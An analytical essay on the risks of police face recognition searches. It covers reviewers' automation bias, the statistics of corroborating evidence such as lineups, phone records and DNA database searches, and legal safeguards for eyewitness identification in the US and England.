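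Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge pairs of faces before and after seeing the system's verdict. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, instead showed the verdict alongside the faces.

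Stewart and Kukucka's experiment was closer to a police search. Its 149 participants compared each security camera image with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the crime took place, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard.

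| Study | What reviewers saw | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Howard and colleagues | A "same" or "different" label | Ratings shifted by one step on a seven-point scale |
| Hua and colleagues | A wrong verdict, after their own first answer | Accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% to 45% of its earlier level |
| Kokje and colleagues | A wrong verdict beside the faces | Accuracy 19% to 29% lower than with a right verdict |
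| Stewart and Kukucka | A random confidence score | Average likeness rating of 4.2 out of 7 with the top score and 3.2 with the bottom one; no effect on whom they picked |
| Stewart and Kukucka | A random criminal record | 51% of those who picked someone chose this man; 23% chose the Coast Guard veteran |

Hua's result is the clearest evidence that seeing a wrong verdict harms reviewers' judgment, because the same people judged the same pairs before and after seeing the verdict. In Kokje's experiments, the pairs that the algorithm got wrong may have been harder to judge, which would explain some of the gap.

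Confidence scores did not affect whom people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, perhaps because all three scores sounded high. The two tasks also used candidates of different races, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record has more influence than a score. But the result for convictions is directly relevant to cases like Kimberlee Williams's, because a detective who knows about a suspect's record may see a stronger likeness.

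Machine verdicts also improve people's accuracy overall. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 65% to 79% after participants saw the system's verdict, because the verdict was usually right. But the system alone would have scored 92%, so participants overruled many correct verdicts as well as accepting wrong ones. A police reviewer has the narrower job of catching the system's mistakes, and seeing a verdict can make the reviewer worse at that even if it raises their average accuracy.

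People rely on the machine most when they are unsure. Hua's participants switched to a wrong verdict on 33% of the pairs where they had initially been guessing, compared with 7% of those where they had felt certain. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm biased people more when masks covered part of the face. A hood or a blurred image may have the same effect.

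Warnings are unlikely to solve this. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the labels even after the researchers told them not to. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Awareness may help, but changing what the reviewer sees is a more direct remedy.

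### Would a second reviewer help?

Detroit requires two examiners and a supervisor to agree on a match, and the EU's rule will generally require two people to agree. If each of two reviewers accepts 21% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%. But the share of true matches accepted also falls, from 67% with one reviewer to 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, with two. Of the 45 right and 100 wrong candidates in the earlier example, about 20 right and four wrong would remain. Most approved candidates would then be the right person, but the reviewers would have missed more than half of the offenders on the lists.

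Two reviewers' errors are correlated because both see the same lookalike, and one who fools the first reviewer is more likely than average to fool the second. If every reviewer made mistakes on exactly the same pairs of faces, the second would catch none of the first's mistakes. The share of false matches that both reviewers accept equals the square of the average acceptance rate plus the variance of that rate across pairs. Suppose that reviewers accept half of the false matches 2% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average is still 21%, but both reviewers accept 8% of the false matches, almost twice the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent.

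The same effect reduces the cost. Some true matches are easy for everyone, so two reviewers would agree on more than 45% of them.

Experiments on people working in pairs show a similar limit. Howard and colleagues cite work by Dowsett and colleagues in which pairs did no better than their better member, or did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. One member may have persuaded the other. Reviewers working separately would avoid this, but the same lookalike could still mislead them both.

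Averaging the reviewers' ratings can work better than giving each of them a veto, because a confident judgement then counts for more than a hesitant one. Phillips and colleagues found that combining one examiner's ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, but they tested only 20 pairs of faces, which the examiner and the algorithm had judged independently. In a police search, the algorithm has already chosen the candidate, so the reviewer mostly sees faces that it scored highly. Merino and colleagues found no sign that agencies combine judgements in this way.

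A police force could make the second check more informative by giving the second reviewer a different photograph of the candidate or another frame from the video. A likeness that depends on one angle or expression might then disappear, though none of these studies tested this.

### Design choices

Hiding similarity scores from reviewers should reduce their accuracy only slightly. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the algorithm's verdict raised average accuracy by about 1%, and that it helped only when the verdict was right. The order of search results can also mislead reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka describe a test in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match. Face search software could likewise shuffle the candidates and withhold their criminal records until the reviewer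 has decided. Reviewers will still know that an algorithm selected the candidates, so some automation bias will remain.

Asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's verdict has had mixed results. In the final experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people judged each pair alone and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. They then accepted a wrong verdict in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw verdicts from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions they had already made the same mistake as the algorithm, so they weren't shown the verdict or prompted to reconsider. In total, the algorithm's errors went uncorrected in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when people saw verdicts from the start. Letting people ask for the verdict did not improve accuracy either, because they asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow it.

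Deciding before seeing the software's score therefore protects a reviewer who would have been right alone, but it doesn't help when the software returns a lookalike whom the reviewer would also have mistaken for the suspect. The main argument for it in policing is that it creates a record. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers write down their decision before the score appears and document any later change. A supervisor could then see that an examiner had called a match doubtful until the software showed 95%. Requiring written reasons as well would make a weak comparison easier to challenge, but no direct evidence shows that it would improve accuracy, and the analyst in Williams's case had no trouble listing consistent features. A false match would be harder to justify on a form that also asked for every visible difference and whether the image could show such differences.

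The evidence for a blind second review is stronger. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants judged evidence after learning what a fictional super-recogniser had decided about it. Their decisions moved towards the super-recogniser's, and those with strong face recognition skills were no less affected. The second reviewer should therefore not know what the first decided. Some rejected candidates need a second review too, because otherwise the second reviewer would know that the first had approved every candidate. Blinding stops the first reviewer's decision from influencing the second, but the two will still share errors caused by a candidate's resemblance to the person being sought.

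Keeping the facts of the case from both reviewers also helps. In an early experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. An alibi is excellent evidence and the investigator should act on it, but the examiner should judge the faces without knowing about it, so that it doesn't count twice.

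Police currently have no routine way of knowing how often reviewers make mistakes, but they could find out by planting false matches. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people to the candidate list who resemble the suspect but cannot be guilty, for example because they died before the crime. Picking one is therefore a known error. A reviewer who accepts 21% of such faces has about a 9% chance of rejecting all of them in a test with ten, and less than a 1% chance in a test with 20. The planted faces must be real lookalikes, because a poor reviewer could pass an easy test. The software must also remove them before a name reaches a detective.

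Planted cases could also keep reviewers alert when false matches are rare. Kokje and colleagues compared sets in which 50%, 10% and 5% of the pairs showed different people. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a machine's verdict helped people with rare mismatches but could also bias them. The problem would be worst when a very strict threshold makes nearly every flag right. Stewart and Kukucka propose planting faces but did not test the idea, so its effect on reviewers' accuracy is unknown.

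Reviewers also need to be able to answer "inconclusive", and that answer must mean that no name goes to the investigator. Confidence carries some information, since people in the time-pressure experiment were right on 57% of their initial guesses and 74% of the answers they felt sure about. But Merino's participants remained confident about images in which they could not tell people apart, so many reviewers will not use the option when they should. A force should therefore set a minimum image quality and refuse to compare anything below it. None of the experiments here compared reviewers with and without an "inconclusive" option, and Edakoth counted "not sure" as a rejection, which assumes that an agency would do the same.

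Hua and colleagues showed people each pair for two, five or ten seconds and found that viewing time made little difference to their final accuracy, which was 78% with two seconds and 80% with ten. People changed their answers more often after the shortest viewing. On pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% with two seconds of viewing and 31% with ten. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system gave only two wrong verdicts in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

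An examiner in a criminal case may have days, so a minimum time per comparison is probably less useful than a limit on how many faces the examiner reviews. The experiment with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces directly supports using a short list. A cap on searches per shift has only indirect support, from research showing that people get worse at matching faces the longer they continue. Either limit would reduce how many searches a unit can complete, and a short list will sometimes leave out the offender. Missing the offender is tolerable when the search is for an investigative lead, because police can still look for the offender by other means.

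## What counts as independent corroboration?

Evidence corroborates a flag only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the flag were wrong. Suppose that Mark, whom a face search returned after the petrol station robbery, is innocent. His phone was probably somewhere else during the robbery, so officers would probably discover the mistake if they checked its location. If they showed his photograph to the cashier instead, she might well pick him, because the software chose him for looking like the robber.

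Under this definition, it doesn't matter who collected the evidence or how many people agree. Officials often just ask for more evidence. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, said of face recognition hits that "there better be a lot more that goes along with that", according to Reason. But in Jalil Richardson's case, the only known evidence besides the face recognition hit was lineup identifications.

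### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the weight of evidence with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the flag is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the flag is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and a ratio below 1 means that it points towards innocence. The ratio changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

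In the earlier example of a gallery of one million faces, the search returned 0.45 right candidates for every wrong one, so the odds that a candidate was right were 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

The ratio has to allow for what investigators already know, a point Mortera and Dawid make in *Probability and evidence* (2008) about evidence that arrives partway through a case. After a face search, police know that the candidate resembles the offender. To weigh a lineup identification, they would need to know how often witnesses pick an innocent lookalike. Witnesses do this more often than they pick an innocent suspect whom police found in some other way.

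### What a lineup adds to a face match

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports an experiment that measured this with 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant learned a man's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a short break, the participant looked at six photographs, one at a time. Some lineups included the man, who played the part of the culprit. Others replaced him with the most similar other man that an algorithm found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs.

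Participants picked the culprit from 54.9% of the lineups that included him. The table divides that figure by the share who picked an innocent man. The starting odds of 0.45 to 1 are illustrative and stay the same throughout, so only the lineup's value as evidence changes.

| Innocent man in the lineup | How often participants picked him | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after a pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
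| An average filler | 6.4% | 8.5 | 79% |
| Closest match from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 6.7 | 75% |
| Closest match from 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.3 | 74% |
| Closest match from 24,000 | 20.2% | 2.7 | 55% |

The first row shows roughly what would happen to an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit, based on dividing the filler picks in the 500-photograph lineups equally among the five fillers. With a lookalike from the largest gallery, a witness's choice raises the probability of guilt from 31% to only 55%.

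The 20.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from about 21 picks in just over 100 lineups, with only six different lookalikes. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 14% up to 29%, and a ratio from about 4 down to 2. Different people saw the lineups that contained the culprit, and two of the six culprits were different, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable. All the photographs showed African-American men. The participants had also studied several pictures of the culprit minutes earlier, while a real witness may have seen him once, weeks before.

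Two differences between the experiment and police practice suggest that the problem is worse in real cases. First, police may search a larger gallery, which is likely to contain a closer lookalike. The search in Robert Williams's case covered about 49 million photographs. Second, the fillers in the experiment were chosen because they resembled the culprit, but the ACLU argues in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, which Reason quotes, that police choose fillers who resemble the candidate. If so, the candidate may be the only person in the lineup who looks much like the offender.

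The researchers also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin. Average confidence in a wrong choice was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and the middle one was statistically significant. The averages also include people who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone.

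A second witness, like a second reviewer, adds less than the first because the same lookalike can fool both. Multiplying their ratios of 2.7 to get 7.4 would therefore overstate the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a similar mistake by the prosecutor in the Los Angeles trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery. An expert witness multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache, blond hair and a ponytail, and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. These features weren't independent, since men with beards often have moustaches. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

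An Indiana law similar to Detroit's rule took effect in 2026. It bars police from holding a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

### Grading other confirmations

An officer can grade any other confirmation by asking how often an innocent candidate would produce it. The grades below are rough judgements for a typical face search.

| Confirmation | Weight | Would an innocent candidate produce it? |
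| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun of the same algorithm on the same image | None | Yes, because the software repeats the same calculation |
| Second algorithm | Weak | Often, since algorithms share some of their worst errors |
| Officer's visual comparison | Weak, or none if the image is poor | Often, because a likeness is the reason for the flag |
| Social media photographs of the face | Weak | Often, because a lookalike still looks alike in other pictures |
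| Lineup after the search | Weak | Often, if the gallery was large |
| Similar criminal record | Weak | Often, if the gallery holds police photographs |
| Living nearby | Very weak | Usually, if the gallery is local |
| Phone location | Moderate to strong | Rarely, unless the candidate is often in the area |
| Payment records | Moderate to strong | Rarely, though honest customers also pay |
| Recovered property | Strong if the item is identifiable | Rarely, though an innocent person may have bought it |
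| Fingerprints or DNA | Very strong if the offender left them | Very rarely |

An officer's comparison adds some evidence when the images are sharp. The results of Edakoth and colleagues give a ratio of about 3 for the most convincing false matches and almost 8 for the least convincing. But police can't multiply this ratio by the one for a lineup, because the officer has already rejected the candidates who look least like the offender. The innocent people who reach the lineup are therefore the ones a witness is most likely to mistake for the offender.

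A second algorithm is better than a rerun because it may rely on different features of the face. But the four algorithms in the same study shared some errors. Three pairs of faces were among the top-scoring false matches of two algorithms, which would almost never happen across millions of comparisons if the errors were unrelated. The overlap doesn't show how often a second algorithm would reject a false match, because a pair missing from its top-scoring false matches may still have scored above the threshold. A police force would have to measure that rate on its own false matches before relying on a second algorithm for corroboration.

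Social media pictures are more useful for details other than the face. A tattoo that the offender lacks is strong evidence against a match, and so is a post from another state on the day of the crime.

A criminal record or a nearby address can look incriminating even when it is explained by which photographs were searched. A search of arrest photographs mostly returns people with records, as Kimberlee Williams's case showed. A conviction for a crime committed by the same unusual method would carry more weight, provided that reviewers did not know about it when they compared the faces.

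Suppose that 90% of the people who commit robberies in a city live there, as do 80% of the innocent people returned by a search of the local police database. Living in the city then has a ratio of only 1.1, while living elsewhere has a ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds. Wherever most people in the gallery are local, an officer will likewise learn more from an address that doesn't fit than from one that does.

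Phone, payment and property records can be much stronger because they don't depend on anyone's appearance, but their weight depends on the details. A phone mast may cover thousands of homes, and if Mark lives in one of them, his phone will connect to that mast on most nights. A stolen watch with a matching serial number is better evidence than a jacket like the thief's. Even identifiable property can have an innocent explanation, as in Richardson's case, where the man who reported the crime had unknowingly bought the stolen car.

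Forensic scientists also distinguish between where a trace came from, what a person did, and whether that was a crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a DNA match most directly helps establish the source of a trace. Mark's fingerprint on the shop door shows that he touched it, perhaps when he bought petrol, whereas a print inside the till would be much harder to explain. A card payment can even weaken the case against him. If the camera shows only that a man was in the shop that day, the payment may confirm that the man was Mark but also explain why he was there.

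Independent evidence may also be too weak to justify an arrest. The encyclopedia gives an example that starts with a 1% probability of guilt. The suspect's blood type matches a stain at the scene, which would be true of 6.3% of innocent people. A witness also places him nearby, which would happen with 40% of innocent people and 70% of guilty ones. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability of guilt to only 22%.

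### Checking for innocence

A rule that requires corroboration lets an officer stop checking as soon as one finding fits the suspicion. An officer who makes enough checks will usually find something that fits, so a single such finding is weak evidence.

Suppose an officer compares a candidate's car, clothing, build, workplace and friends with what is known about the offender. In this invented example, each check fits a guilty person 60% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, independently of the others. A fit on one check chosen beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 2. But an innocent candidate has an 83% chance of fitting at least one of the five. If exactly one check fits and the officer reports only that one, the candidate will seem more likely to be guilty, even though the five results together have a ratio of about 0.2 and lower the probability of guilt from 31% to 9%.

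The same applies when a witness doesn't pick the suspect from a lineup. The Notre Dame results suggest how much that should count when the suspect came from the largest gallery.

| Witness's response | If the suspect is guilty | If he is an innocent lookalike | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the suspect | 54.9% | 20.2% | 2.7 | 55% |
| Picks nobody | 30.4% | 37.5% | 0.8 | 27% |
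| Picks a filler | 14.7% | 42.3% | 0.35 | 14% |

Picking a filler (a lineup member known to be innocent) was stronger evidence of the suspect's innocence than picking nobody, because participants often missed a culprit who was in the lineup. A filler pick should count as evidence that the suspect is innocent, and a warrant application should mention it, though a detective may see the lineup as wasted.

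Police should therefore also be required to look for evidence that the candidate is innocent, even after they have found corroboration. Eurasia Review argues that they should investigate a credible alibi or a conflicting description before making an arrest. At a minimum, they should try to find out where the candidate was at the time of the crime and compare features that the face search ignored, such as height, tattoos or a pregnancy. They should also check how the candidate's other photographs ranked, since research cited in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* suggests that low ranks may mean the person in the probe image is not in the gallery.

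An alibi can end a case, for example when a timesheet shows that the suspect was at a workplace 400 miles away. But police shouldn't count the lack of an alibi as corroboration, because an innocent person who was asleep at home may not have one. An alibi from an employer's records is generally stronger than one from a brother, who might vouch for a guilty man as readily as for an innocent one.

Questions could warn a guilty suspect, but many of these checks use material that police already hold or can obtain without contacting him. If he is likely to hurt someone or flee, officers may have good reason to arrest him first, but they should then make the checks immediately.

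### Taking the flag away

Eurasia Review proposes testing corroboration by removing the name that the software suggested and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence. The test also has to exclude anything that rests on the same resemblance. In Richardson's case, that would exclude the match and both lineup identifications, leaving no known evidence. In Kimberlee Williams's case, only her old convictions would remain.

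The test is too strict if "independently obtained" means that police would have found the evidence anyway. Officers would never have asked for Mark's phone records without the face match, but the match did not affect whether his phone was at the petrol station. Evidence found because of a flag can still be independent in content. The test should therefore exclude the flag as evidence of Mark's guilt but accept it as the reason police looked at him.

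Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, give an example of why the order in which evidence is found shouldn't matter. In one case, a weak eyewitness account leads police to a suspect, whose DNA then matches a stain. In the other, a DNA database produces the suspect, and police then find the same weak eyewitness account. The jury hears the same evidence in both cases, so it should react the same way. The argument assumes that the DNA and eyewitness evidence are independent, and a lineup held after a face search does not meet that condition.

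A harder question is whether the other evidence must be enough without the match. Suppose Mark's phone record is vague and would also fit one innocent candidate in 20, giving a ratio of 20. With the face match, the phone record raises his odds of being the robber from 0.45 to 9, a probability of 90%. Without the match, he is one of perhaps 500,000 people in the city, and the phone record raises his probability to about 1 in 25,000. A rule that required the other evidence to be enough by itself would therefore reject a fairly strong case.

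Detroit's rule and a literal reading of Maryland's law take this strict approach. It will lose some cases like Mark's, but there is a good reason for it. Real detectives don't know that the starting odds are 0.45. Depending on the gallery, the image and the threshold, the odds could be a tenth of that, and Mark's probability of guilt would then be 47% instead of 90%. A looser rule would let the match count if something specific to the crime also connected the candidate to it. That would be reasonable for a police force that had measured how often its matches are right, but hardly any force has.

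Evidence can also pass the test even if the flag influenced it. A fingerprint comparison would still stand without the face match, but an examiner who knew about the match may have been more inclined to see similarities. Police can avoid this by not telling the examiner about the face search.

### What the DNA dispute shows about search size

Courts and statisticians have argued since the 1990s about suspects whom police find by searching a DNA database. In 1992 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a strict form of the removal test, in which laboratories test further parts of the suspect's DNA and the court hears only the statistics for those parts. Balding and Donnelly objected that an old or damaged sample may have nothing more to test, in which case the prosecution would lose strong evidence.

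A second report in 1996 took another approach, multiplying a profile's frequency by the size of the database searched. This became important in the case of John Puckett. In 2008 a search of 338,000 profiles identified him as the only match to traces from Diana Sylvester, who was raped and murdered in California in 1972. An expert testified that about one Caucasian man in 1.1 million would share the profile. According to *False positives*, a statistics blog post from Probably?, little else connected Puckett to the crime besides earlier rape convictions and his presence in the area at the time. The defence's DNA expert, Bicka Barlow, used the 1996 report's method and got about 1 in 3, which made the match look unimpressive.

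The 1996 report compared a database search to repeatedly tossing a set of coins. If all the coins land heads on the first toss, they are probably biased, but given enough tosses, even fair coins will all land heads by chance.

Critics reply that a court is trying one person, not the whole database. Donnelly and Friedman, in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, call the council's analysis badly mistaken. Balding and Donnelly imagine a database of everyone on earth in which exactly one person matches. That person must be the source, yet multiplying the match probability by the size of the database would make the match worthless as evidence. They argue that a search slightly strengthens a match, because it also excludes everyone else in the database. Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, likewise defends admitting the unadjusted probability, although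 he criticises the reasoning of the courts that did so.

In *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012) describe the critics' position as prevailing and best supported, but note that some professional bodies still recommended otherwise.

The critics are right about the weight of the match, but Barlow's figure matters for the probability of guilt. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the killer was in the database, and that everyone in it was equally likely to be him. The search would find him if he was there, and would otherwise produce an average of 0.31 innocent matches. The odds that a single match is the killer are therefore 1 to 0.31, or about 3.25 to 1, which is a probability of 76%.

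The critics' method gives the same answer. Each person in the database starts with a chance of 1 in 676,000. The match multiplies those odds by 1.1 million, and excluding everyone else in the database doubles them, which again gives 3.25 to 1. The calculation must account for the size of the database exactly once, either through low starting odds or by discounting the match. Ignoring it would make the case look far too strong.

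When the odds are 3.25 to 1, a modest independent fact makes a large difference. If only one in ten of the other men in the database had been in the area in 1972, Puckett's presence there would raise the odds to about 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. His convictions would add less if most men in the database were convicted offenders.

A DNA search strengthens the case against the person who matches, because each mismatch excludes someone else, barring a laboratory error. This argument doesn't carry over to face searches, because a low similarity score doesn't exclude anyone. A blurred picture of the offender may score poorly against his own custody photograph.

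A larger face gallery also weakens some of the evidence police collect afterwards. An innocent man who happens to share the offender's DNA profile will not usually look like him, unless they are brothers, so an eyewitness can still provide independent evidence. An innocent candidate found by a face search will look like the offender, and the larger the gallery, the closer the likeness is likely to be. A lineup is therefore much better corroboration for a DNA match than for a face match.

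## How do safeguards for human witnesses differ?

Eyewitnesses also mistake one person for another, and courts have dealt with their errors for much longer than with software errors. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, says in Forensic Magazine's *Improving Eyewitness Identification Key to Protecting Innocent People* that more than 70% of DNA exonerations involved a mistaken eyewitness. Some of the safeguards psychologists have developed for eyewitnesses would also work for face searches, while others are specific to human memory. Face searches also need a few safeguards that witnesses don't.

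### Nine recommendations for lineups

*Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) compares a lineup to an experiment. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the offender, and the witness's choice tests that hypothesis. The fillers act as a control, because a witness who is guessing will usually pick one of them. An officer who hints at which person is the suspect invalidates the test.

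Wells and five other psychologists updated this advice in 2020 for the American Psychology-Law Society. They kept its four recommendations (on fillers, instructions, double-blind administration and confidence statements) and added five more.

| Recommendation | Error it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Interview the witness early, before any lineup | Later information alters the memory, or police learn too late that the witness barely saw the offender |
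| Have evidence against the suspect before holding a lineup | A witness picks an innocent person whom police had little reason to suspect |
| Use an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect | The administrator steers the witness, perhaps by accident |
| Choose fillers who keep the suspect from standing out | The witness picks the only person who fits the description |
| Tell the witness that the offender may not be there | The witness assumes he is and picks the closest likeness |
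| Ask at once how confident the witness is | Praise or news of an arrest makes the witness surer later |
| Record the whole procedure on video | Nobody can check afterwards what the officer or witness said |
| Do not repeat the procedure with the same witness and suspect | The witness recognises the suspect from the first lineup |
| Avoid showing the witness one suspect alone, known as a showup | Without fillers, every wrong choice falls on the suspect |

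Lineup instructions have some of the clearest experimental support. In 1981 Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and then showed some of them lineups without the vandal. Of these witnesses, 78% picked an innocent person when the instructions implied that the vandal was there, compared with 33% when the instructions let them reject the whole lineup.

In another experiment, which Wells described in 1993, 54% of witnesses picked the culprit from a six-person lineup and 21% picked nobody. Other witnesses saw the same lineup with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced. Only 32% of them picked nobody, so most of those who would have recognised the culprit apparently chose someone else. Psychologists call this relative judgement, because the witness compares the faces and picks the one most like the offender. A face search without a threshold has the same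 weakness, since it returns the closest faces even when the offender is not in the gallery.

The choice of fillers affects witnesses' accuracy as well as fairness to the suspect. Colloff, Wade and Strange, in *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, tested 8,925 people using suspects with a distinctive feature, such as a scar. Some lineups hid the feature or copied it onto the fillers, while others let the suspect stand out. When he stood out, people picked him more often and were worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one.

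A double-blind lineup guards against two kinds of influence by keeping the administrator from knowing who the suspect is. An administrator who knows can influence the witness's choice, as Greathouse and Kovera found in 2009, at least when the instructions also pushed witnesses to choose. The administrator can also influence what the witness says afterwards. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, every participant watched security footage and then picked an innocent person. Those who were told "Good, you identified the actual suspect" remembered being more certain and having had a better view than those who were told nothing. Recording the witness's confidence before any feedback avoids this.

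The ban on repeated procedures is based on similar research, which New Jersey's Supreme Court reviewed in *State v. Brandon M. Washington* in 2024. A witness who has picked someone's photograph tends to pick that person again, and may also pick someone whose photograph they saw earlier but did not choose. In either case, the witness may be remembering the photograph instead of the crime.

The case for evidence-based suspicion rests mainly on arithmetic. The Notre Dame lineup experiment gave a likelihood ratio of 8.5 when the innocent suspect had no special resemblance to the culprit. At that ratio, a witness's pick of the suspect raises the probability of guilt to 89% if half of the suspects police put in lineups are guilty, but only to 49% if one in ten is. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*, most experiments use an even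 split of guilty and innocent suspects, but the real proportion is unknown and probably varies between police forces.

US police can ignore much of this advice without violating the federal constitution. The Supreme Court lets judges exclude identifications that police obtained through unnecessarily suggestive methods, but the law review article *Self-Policing* describes the Court's rules as broad and deferential. The Court has left the details to others. In a New Jersey court brief, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive. This would extend the usual idea of suggestion, because even a perfectly run lineup can mislead a witness if the software has picked out a lookalike.

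### How much is a witness's confidence worth?

Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that a witness's confidence at the first lineup is informative if the lineup is run properly, and that ignoring it can harm innocent suspects as well as let guilty ones go. They think it goes too far to treat confidence as a poor guide to accuracy, as many lawyers learned to do from older research, or to advise juries to disregard it, as some courts do. A jury that hears only a confident witness in court may not learn that she hesitated at the start. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, read the trial records of people later cleared by DNA and found that in more than half of the eyewitness cases, the witness had been unsure or had failed to pick the defendant at first.

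Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) also defend human memory as evidence because people can say how certain they are, give a vaguer answer or admit that they don't know. A witness's low confidence is therefore a useful warning to police.

A witness's high confidence is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Colloff and colleagues, unfair lineups, in which the suspect stood out, reduced accuracy at every level of confidence, including the highest. Early studies of real police lineups found that confident witnesses were more accurate, but the investigating officers who ran those lineups knew who the suspect was and could have influenced both the witness's choice and confidence.

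The probability that a confidently identified suspect is guilty also depends on the proportion of suspects who are guilty. Suppose that in an experiment where half the lineups contain the culprit, 95% of the suspects picked with high confidence are guilty. A guilty suspect is then 19 times as likely as an innocent one to be picked with high confidence (a likelihood ratio of 19). If only one in ten suspects in real lineups is guilty, the same ratio gives a 68% probability that a suspect picked with high confidence is guilty.

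Police should record how confident a witness is when they first identify someone, and give that confidence weight if the lineup was fair and there was already evidence against the suspect. They should be more cautious when the suspect was found through a face search. An innocent person found this way may seem familiar to the witness because they strongly resemble the culprit, and there is too little research on such lineups to know how often confident witnesses identify the wrong person.

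### Code D and the Turnbull warning

England and Wales have more detailed national rules. Code D, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), requires police to record a witness's first description of the offender before any identification procedure. They then usually show the witness a video lineup of the suspect and at least eight other people of similar age and appearance. An officer from outside the investigation runs the lineup, shows all the images at least twice and warns the witness that the offender may not be among them. The suspect's solicitor can see the images beforehand and object to them.

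Under Code D, the officer running the identification procedure may still know who the suspect is, so the code is less strict than a double-blind rule. Detroit's rules keep someone out of a lineup if a face match is the only evidence against him, but Code D generally requires police to hold an identification procedure if the suspect disputes being the offender and an eyewitness may be able to identify him. This protects someone police wrongly suspect for reasons other than a face match, since the witness may not pick him. The procedure is riskier for someone found through a face search, and its result tells police less.

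At trial in England and Wales, if the case depends wholly or largely on a disputed identification, the judge must tell the jury to be especially careful, under a 1976 Court of Appeal decision, *R v Turnbull*. The judge must also explain that a convincing witness can be wrong, and so can several witnesses. The judge then reminds the jury of the circumstances, such as the light, the distance, how long the witness watched, and any differences between the witness's first description and the defendant's appearance.

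*Turnbull* also requires the judge to stop the case if the identification is poor and no other evidence supports it. But by then the defendant may have spent months in custody. The supporting evidence could also be a second identification by someone misled by the same resemblance.

### Informants and anonymous tips

Police often compare a face match to an anonymous tip. Kimberlee Williams's case involved both, because an unidentified person on a tip-sharing network gave Maryland police her name, apparently after a face search. US law on tips shows what treating a face match as a tip would require.

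Before 1983, courts asked separately whether an informant was truthful and how he knew what he claimed. That year, in *Illinois v. Gates*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances together. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an unsigned letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of selling drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and Lance would fly there and drive back with drugs in the boot. Officers confirmed that Lance flew to Florida, stayed in a room registered to his wife and headed north by car the next morning. The Court upheld the search warrant because the writer had known about travel plans that a stranger could not easily guess.

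*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) concerned a much less detailed tip. An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found someone who fitted the description, frisked him and found a gun. The Court held unanimously that the search was illegal. Anyone at the bus stop could have seen the plaid shirt, so describing it did not show that the caller knew about the gun. The Court wrote that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a particular person.

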